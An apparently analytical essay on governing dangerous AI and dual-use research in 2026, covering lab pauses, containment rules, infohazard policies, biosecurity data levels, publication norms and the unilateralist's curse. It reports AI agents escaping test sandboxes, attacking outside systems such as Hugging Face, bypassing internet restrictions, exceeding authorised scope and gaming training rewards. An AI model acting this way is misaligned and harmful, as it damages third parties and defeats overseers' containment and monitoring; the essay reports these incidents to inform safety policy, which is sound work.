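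When several developers use one contractor, the same mistake can affect all of them. Sharing a contractor could also make mistakes easier to catch, provided each developer does its own check of the setup and tells the others what it finds. Suppose a contractor makes the same error in three developers' tests, and each developer's check would miss it 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time, whereas none of the developers would catch it if they all trusted the contractor and didn't check.

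In a letter to Meta in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Anthropic had by then begun to write its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

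- keep the test offline by default, and verify this before each evaluation
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox, before the real test
- confirm that each task has a solution
- state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions instead of describing the environment
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end any run that goes out of bounds

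These rules would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents, since verifying the connection would have been enough. They are weaker where a test needs the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access, so a check for accidental access would not have prevented them. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

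The list of known cases is probably incomplete. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and METR wants companies to log them systematically. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard each company has searched.

A company can also fail to apply a safeguard that it has already built. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report. An inventory of where each safeguard was running would probably have revealed the gap, since it resulted from neither pressure from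 a competitor nor a new attack on the filters.

### The pause pledge in Anthropic's scaling policy

Developers can also change a precondition because they no longer want to be bound by it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

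The revised policy relies partly on published goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy, and says that many will need company-wide effort. Public goals can help a company organise this work and let outsiders see when it falls behind. But unlike an unmet precondition, a missed goal does not require the company to stop work.

The argument for the change, as for Karnofsky's escape clause, is that less careful rivals may overtake a developer that pauses alone. That developer would also lose influence over industry standards and the chance to study the most capable models.

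The objection is that the exception applies exactly when developers are most tempted to cut corners. If two developers are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so each can cite the other as its reason to continue. Each also judges its own lead, usually without knowing about its rivals' unreleased work.

The competitive argument is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse. Withholding a model can be pointless if a rival has an equivalent one, but a company's poor containment does harm even if its rivals' containment is also poor. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, did not mean that the organisations Claude broke into would have been broken into anyway. A company could therefore reasonably make its release rules depend on what competitors do, while refusing unconditionally to run a dangerous model in an untested sandbox.

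Anthropic has since argued for rules that would also bind its rivals, saying in August that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. Such rules would address the competitive argument better than a unilateral pledge, but they offer no protection until the other companies agree.

### What made work stop

In February 2026, Transformer published an article on the policy change titled *The end of voluntary pauses*. Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both voluntarily paused some of their work.

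| Work that stopped in 2026 | Main cause | What had to be true before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training tasks, about a month from April | Flawed tasks were appearing faster than staff could review them | Each repaired task passed a new review |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations, from 23 July | Break-ins | Live blocking and stronger isolation inside the company; new rules for outside testers |
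| Anthropic: higher-risk training tasks, several weeks in summer | Break-ins | Live monitoring; manual review or a better monitor for some tasks |
| OpenAI: Astra work below its new security standard, 7 August | A finding about the model's ability | The work met the standard |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks | Hugging Face incident and concern about Astra | Stronger isolation, tested by simulated attacks, and wider monitoring |
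| OpenAI: largest planned training run, until 28 August | Hugging Face incident and concern about Astra | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, September | An agent got around internet restrictions | OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |

A rule written beforehand mattered in the Astra case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development at the "Critical" level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level and was pausing any Astra work that did not meet its strengthened security controls. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, although a model from the same family had later helped compromise OpenAI's own systems.

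OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra met the Critical threshold, which *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Without the safety buffer that Karnofsky recommended, the rule would have applied only to confirmed cases, and Astra work could have continued under the weaker controls for most of August.

The incident still influenced the result, since OpenAI was already tightening security in response. The framework required stronger protection for Astra during development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how strong that protection had to be. A company with the same written rule but no recent accident might have accepted much weaker controls.

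The causes of the two-week training pause are harder to separate, because in August OpenAI cited both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. The incident was plainly the main cause of OpenAI's earlier stops. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped research work in which models could run code or use online tools, then decided case by case what could resume. By 25 July it had also ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and begun isolating copies of its weights.

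OpenAI's September pause was a response to another incident involving its agents, though news reports differ on which one. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run had got past an internet restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

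Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because testing showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This check before release protected customers, but OpenAI had already built the model and still had to contain it.

Anthropic's earlier stops are better evidence that a company can act before anyone outside is hurt. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults, and reinstated them only after repairs. Training could continue during the freeze, so it disrupted work less than a full pause would have.

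A later experiment suggests that the April work was worthwhile. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could be made to reward it. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. Faulty tasks made up a much larger share of this training than they would of normal training, so the experiment shows what they can cause but not how much they contributed to the real incidents.

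Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Written exit criteria make it harder for people to declare a problem solved out of impatience. But the criteria covered only the systems that Anthropic had thought to include, and the company says the work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. At least one of the break-ins had happened by then.

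### Whether work resumed too soon

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It has said that it required safeguards such as isolation, monitoring and evidence of aligned behaviour, but outsiders cannot check whether the run met them. Twenty-three days later, an agent got past an internet restriction. OpenAI detected this and stopped the affected run, so its monitoring and stopping rule had improved since June. But the agent had still reached outside its environment, and OpenAI then paused much more work, which suggests that it no longer considered its August safeguards sufficient.

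Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August, before it had finished investigating why its models behaved as they did and before METR had begun an independent review. On 2 September Representative Casar (2026) asked whether the company would hold back comparable training or deployments until that review was complete. He also complained that Anthropic had not released its logs, so nobody outside the company could test its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents.

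Waiting for METR's review would have taken at least eight weeks, its initial length. That seems too long for ordinary training tasks once the containment works. The case for waiting is stronger where a model has hacking tools and reduced safeguards, because we don't yet know whether it would attack a real target if containment failed again. Anthropic partly made this distinction by keeping some high-risk training tasks on hold, but it had already resumed outside cyber evaluations under the new rules.

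Competition did not prevent these pauses, but they did not strongly test whether a company would stop while its rivals continued. Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a training pause after the incidents (Nolan, 2026). Both companies slowed down in the same summer and under public scrutiny, so neither fell as far behind as it might have by pausing alone. OpenAI's September pause is somewhat better evidence, since the company says it suffered a real competitive disadvantage.

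The conditions for safe work also kept changing. OpenAI's August plan still allowed some research work to fetch live internet pages through a controlled service, with case-by-case approval. By November, OpenAI favoured a complete ban on live access. A project approved to fetch live pages under the August plan would have failed the November standard, so a team whose project lasts more than a few months should set dates for rechecking its preconditions.

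## Who should decide on building and on code release

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when their work was safe enough to resume. Most research teams likewise don't need an outsider's permission to build a dual-use tool. Several outsiders can still stop a project or limit its release, but they learn about it at different times and control different things.

| Decision-maker | What they see | When they see it | What they can stop |
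|---|---|---|---|
| A named person inside the organisation | The idea, the code and the results | Throughout | Building, running and release |
| Funder | A proposal | Before building | The money |
| Data holder | A request for data and its stated purpose | Before or during building | Use of the data, and sometimes the export of a model trained on it |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Usually once a model exists | Often nothing directly, but they may publish objections |
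| Conference | A finished paper, often with code | After building | Publication at that conference |
| Code host | Published files, often after a complaint | After release | Further downloads from its own site |

People inside a project know the most about it and have the most power to stop it, but they also gain the most from going ahead. Outsiders are usually more independent, but many hear about a tool only when it is finished.

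### Conjecture's three levels of disclosure

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its unusually detailed *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022. The policy covers only information that would help others build more capable AI sooner, but a team could use its procedure for a hacking tool or a biological model.

Under Conjecture's policy, every project was secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. Private information could be shared with a stated group, such as the whole company or another laboratory, and public information with anyone. Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects and code repositories rather than ideas, which are harder to track. It also advised staff to use the private level sparingly, because it is often unclear who belongs to a group.

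At Conjecture, each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which facts they could discuss more widely. A member who wanted to add someone to a secret project first spoke to the project leader, then told the other members, who could object. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator. He settled any objection, could veto a newcomer even if everyone else agreed, and had access to every secret and private project. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version, lists the other executives and research leads who would succeed him.

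Under Conjecture's policy, anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal. Making a project less secret was harder. All its members and the coordinator had to agree before it moved from secret to private. Before it became public, all the members had to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it published the policy.

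The company justified the access lists by calculating how likely a group is to keep every secret. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and their behaviour is independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. For a list of four people it is about 81%. Even at 99% each, the chance for 30 people is only 74%.

Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders. The coordinator would judge whether a leak was deliberate, and if he was the suspect, the next person in line would judge. Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

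These rules are strong on access but hardly address whether to build. When a project began, the coordinator and the project leader discussed what information it covered, who knew about it and how secret it should be. The policy did not require them to ask whether anyone should do the work at all. A team that wants a check before building could add that question to the same meeting, which already brings the right people together before anyone has written code.

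Under the policy, staff were also supposed to share secret and private information verbally by default, to reduce leaks. This conflicts with the earlier advice that a decision-maker should sign and date written reasons. A team can do both by recording only the decision, the expected benefit and harm, and the conditions attached, and leaving out the method.

### Case-by-case review and the criticism of secrecy

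Anthropic has described a looser approach. It has said it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish and judges each release separately, weighing the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI progress. Difficult cases go to a formal review. This allows more judgment than Conjecture's levels, but outsiders know much less about how it works. They cannot tell who the reviewers are, how often they refuse a release, or whether they consider projects before work begins.

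In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biology, computer security and nuclear research handle dangerous information. They accept that secrecy stops outside researchers from finding a system's faults, attacking it to test its defences or learning when it becomes dangerous. Conjecture makes a similar point about colleagues in its list of considerations, noting that they need to share information to avoid duplicate projects and check that people are doing useful work.

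Secrecy can also hide bad judgment. At Conjecture, the chief executive was the coordinator, so the person responsible for the company's success also settled disputes about what its staff could reveal. If he underestimated a danger, few people would have known enough to correct him.

Wasil and colleagues reply that a team can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish. This supports waiting when a team is very unsure, though waiting is not always reversible in practice. For example, a warning about a software flaw loses much of its value if attackers find the flaw first.

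Teams can also have critics review a tool without releasing it to the public. Wasil and colleagues propose a review board drawn from a laboratory's safety and security staff, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release, and private, time-stamped storage for findings. The time stamps would presumably let researchers prove later that they had a result first, which removes one reason to publish quickly. But the board's members would still be employees. A reviewer from another organisation would be more independent, but one more person would then have access to the tool.

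### Funders and review before development

A funder can refuse a project before the team has built anything that could leak. But the funder sees only a proposal, and even the scientists may not know what their tool will be able to do. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a risk-benefit review before a biological AI model is developed if people can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, such as predicting how a virus could escape immunity, or if the developers will train it on sensitive biological data.

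The proposal treats development as beneficial by default, because most biological models so far have posed no substantial risk. Its triggers therefore have to catch the dangerous projects without delaying many others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers propose 1,000 models a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A trigger that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones would send 117 to review, of which 19 would be dangerous. Reviewers would examine about five harmless projects for every dangerous one. That burden seems reasonable if a review takes two weeks, but heavy if it takes six months.

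Funders have two other weaknesses as decision-makers. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the US National Institutes of Health has often written the safety rules for research it funds and left much of the enforcement to the institutions doing the work. They consider both the agency and the institutions too close to the research to judge its risks objectively. The July 2026 US research policy moved some of these judgments to a separate review body. A funder's rules also usually bind only its grantees, so a company that pays for its own tools can ignore them.

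Bloomfield and colleagues also warn against vague rules. Existing policies have relied on scientists to judge whether they "reasonably" anticipate a dangerous result, and two honest scientists can judge that differently. The two triggers for biological models have the same problem unless somebody lists the capabilities and data they cover.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

People who hold unusual data have some control that funders lack, because even a privately funded team may need the data. In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that access to pathogen data should depend on what an AI model could learn from it. Bloomfield and colleagues' companion paper sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) and suggests controls for each.

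| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families likely to cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Users prove their identity and carry hardware keys |
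| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand, with the strictest monitoring |

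The BDL names resemble the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated, so an experiment in a biosafety level 2 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-2 data.

In the secure environments, approved researchers run their code where the data is held and can take away only results that someone has checked, not the records themselves. If they train a model on very hazardous data, the environment should also stop them from exporting the model's weights. A data holder could therefore control both building and release by deciding who may train a model and what may leave the environment.

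Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. The rules would apply to everyone, including companies. The secure environments would need computing power on the scale of AI training, so they ask Congress to pay for a shared environment that small laboratories could use.

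Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The companion paper makes a narrower claim, that more than 100 researchers at a conference supported controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. This is good evidence that they support the principle, but weaker evidence that they support these particular levels.

The scientific case rests partly on what happens when developers leave data out of training, as they did with some viruses for the Evo models. ESM3, a protein model, also did worse on viral tasks after such an exclusion. When researchers retrained Evo 2 on some of the missing sequences, it got better at predicting other human viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The data evidently mattered, and someone without access to them would have found the same improvement harder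 to achieve.

But leaving data out of training does not reliably remove an ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts, even though its developers had removed such sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on an untested assumption. They place the strictest controls on data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, yet some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If these models keep improving, they could learn much of what is dangerous from data in the lower levels, and Bloomfield and colleagues would have to revise the framework.

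Access controls could also delay the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection while praising the framework overall. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. How well this works depends on who can declare the exception and how quickly, because scientists most need the data in the first weeks of an outbreak, when they know least about its size.

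If the controls on data work, they could make open release safer, because a published model is less worrying when the data needed to retrain it for harm are hard to get. This argument is much weaker for hacking tools, since public code and descriptions of old flaws already give a builder plenty to work with. When an agent runs on someone else's language model, the company hosting that model can similarly restrict it by closing the team's account, but only until the team can switch to an open-weight model.

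### Audits and evaluators inside companies

Outside auditors could in principle examine a project between its approval and its release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI later signed agreements to do so with Apollo Research and three other assessors. These evaluators mainly examine the companies' most capable models and the safeguards around them. They might come across a plan for an internal attack generator, and their reports can embarrass a company into changing course, but the pledges do not give them a general right to approve or veto research tools.

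A company could find it harder to abandon a legal duty to undergo audits than a pledge. Illinois acted on this subject in July 2026. Such a duty would affect a decision to build a research tool only if it covered the group doing the work and let the auditor see the plan in advance. An audit of a large developer's safety procedures would not cover a university team with a new tool for finding flaws, or show the auditor that team's plan.

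### Conference rules on safeguards and sharing

Conferences decide much later, but their decisions matter a great deal to academic researchers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers that omit its checklist for authors. One question for 2026 is whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release of data or models" with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and give a short justification, which NeurIPS publishes if it accepts the paper.

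Answering no is generally not a reason for rejection. The guidance recommends measures such as usage rules, limits on access and safety filters, and asks authors for their best effort. The question covers data and models but not code. A hacking agent that is a short program built around someone else's model could arguably fall outside it, although a separate question about harm to society would still apply.

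NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not usually require it. Authors must offer some reasonable way to check their results, and access limited to registered users can be enough. A team that withholds a dangerous tool can therefore meet the rules fairly easily.

USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, puts more pressure on authors to share code and data. For its 2026 conference, it required an ethics appendix analysing how the work affected everyone with a stake in it, and an open-science appendix listing the code and data that reviewers needed. For 2027, it has made the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged, but still requires the open-science appendix.

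A team may withhold an attack program for ethical reasons, but this can conflict with the sharing policy, which makes acceptance conditional on publishing everything that can be made public. secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy* warns that authors who break the sharing policy face rejection even after a conditional acceptance.

USENIX allows authors to keep some material private. Its 2027 rules accept "adversarial risk" as a reason, and its 2026 rules mention attacks that someone could use before defences are in place. In its 2026 call for code and data, USENIX gives exploits for unknown flaws as a possible example of material that authors could withhold, but it still expects them to publish everything else. Carleo and colleagues published some parts of their tool and withheld others, which fits these rules well.

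The 2027 rules require a team that withholds its tool to explain why, but they don't require a team that releases its tool to submit an ethics appendix. Reviewers still assess every paper's ethics, and can ask for more information or recommend rejection. They are likely to examine a release more closely if the danger is obvious, but are less likely to notice a danger that the team never mentions. Requiring an ethics statement from any team that releases an attack tool would correct this imbalance without burdening other teams.

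USENIX asks authors to submit, if at all possible, even material they will not publish, and reviewers must keep it confidential. Someone outside the team can then check a withheld tool, which answers part of the complaint about secrecy. But to protect anonymous review, authors have to share files through anonymous links that do not track visitors, so they cannot keep an access list or tell whether a link has spread. For a truly dangerous tool, the conference would do better to let reviewers run it on a machine the organisers control.

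USENIX says authors should address ethical questions before they start their research, but its organisers normally learn of a paper only when authors register it, a week before it is due. The rules can still influence later projects, because researchers who expect to have to defend a tool may think harder before building it.

### GitHub and exploit code

A code host usually gets involved only after the files are public. Microsoft owns GitHub, the largest code host. In March 2021 a security researcher published code there that demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft had released patches about a week earlier, but attackers were breaking into unpatched servers around the world. GitHub removed the code within hours.

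Some security researchers were angry that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had removed exploit code for a Microsoft product but left exploits for other companies' products online. They also argued that defenders needed the code to test their systems and that a patch already existed. Others thought the removal was sensible because so many servers were still exposed. Both sides had a point, and the dispute was hard to settle partly because GitHub had no clear public rule for such a case.

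GitHub proposed new rules that April and adopted a revised version in June after public comment. The rules explicitly allow dual-use security research, including exploits and malware, and GitHub assumes that people publish it with good intentions. The rules forbid using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims from a repository. If a dual-use project is being abused very widely to support such an attack through GitHub itself, the company may restrict the copy it hosts. It prefers to put the files behind a login and removes them only as a last resort. The owner can appeal.

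These rules are fair to researchers because they depend on actual abuse rather than on how frightening a tool sounds. For the same reason, they do little to prevent a harmful release. A new program that breaks into systems on its own could stay online until people were misusing it through GitHub on a large scale, and by then others would have copied it. A team should therefore not assume that release is safe because a host accepts its code.

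*Know your scientist* proposes that hosts of biological tools adopt stricter controls by admitting users whose research institutions vouch for them, screening what the tools produce and watching for suspicious patterns over time. A host could introduce these controls through its terms of service without waiting for a law. They would work best for a model that runs on the host's own servers.

### The unilateralist's curse

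When several teams could build the same tool, all these decision-makers face what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If each team decides separately, the tool gets built as soon as one of them approves it, and that is likely to be the team that most overestimates the benefits. This can cause harm even if every team is careful and well-meaning.

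Suppose a tool would do 2 units more harm than good, so its true value is −2. Five teams estimate the value as −6, −4, −2, −1 and +3. Their average is right, and four of the five correctly decline to build the tool. The fifth builds it because its own estimate is positive.

The chance that at least one team wrongly approves a harmful tool rises with the number of teams deciding. If each has an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, the overall chance is 10% with one team, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. Wasil and colleagues apply this to AI companies and argue that even if 90% of them are very careful, the others may be the most likely to deploy a dangerous model. They conclude that publishing research for everyone disproportionately helps incautious developers.

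Sharing the decision can reduce the error, depending on the voting rule. The next table assumes five teams, each with an independent 10% chance of misjudging the tool in either direction.

| Rule | Chance a harmful tool goes ahead | Chance a useful tool is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team may go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

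Majority voting does well against both errors. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic team decides for everyone. Conjecture's rule that every member had to approve publication was close to this, and would have kept some harmless work private. That may be worth accepting when a mistake could be catastrophic, but not for a tool that demonstrates known flaws.

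The figures for majority voting depend heavily on the teams making their errors independently. If all five teams rely on the same badly tuned baseline, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote then adds almost nothing. Adding reviewers who use different tests or come from different fields therefore helps more than adding reviewers from the same laboratory.

Sharing plans also creates a risk that they will leak. If each reviewer has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, as in Conjecture's example, the chance that five additional reviewers all keep it is only 77%. Reviewers can usually judge a project from a summary of its purpose, expected abilities and safeguards, without seeing the method. If only the method shows how dangerous the tool is, one or two trusted reviewers may be better than five.

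A team that cannot consult anyone can still learn from what others have declined to build. Suppose it starts out thinking a tool is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and every team judges correctly 90% of the time. Its own favourable assessment raises the chance that the tool is useful to 90%. If it then learns that one equally competent team assessed the idea independently and refused to build it, the chance falls back to 50%. A second such refusal lowers it to 10%. But the absence of a tool is evidence against building it only if other teams considered the idea, and many tools remain unbuilt because nobody thought of them or had the money.

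Teams rarely learn that others have decided against building a tool, because people seldom publish such decisions. A review body that handled proposals from many laboratories could keep a confidential record of them and tell a new applicant that others had rejected a similar project, and why. It could also notice when several groups each justified building a tool on the grounds that someone else would build it anyway. If they all agreed to wait, that justification would be much weaker.

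The most optimistic team has the least reason to join such an arrangement voluntarily. Funders and data holders could require participation before they provide money or data, which would bring in some teams that would otherwise go ahead alone. A conference could require the same of its authors, but only teams that expected to publish there would have a reason to comply before building.
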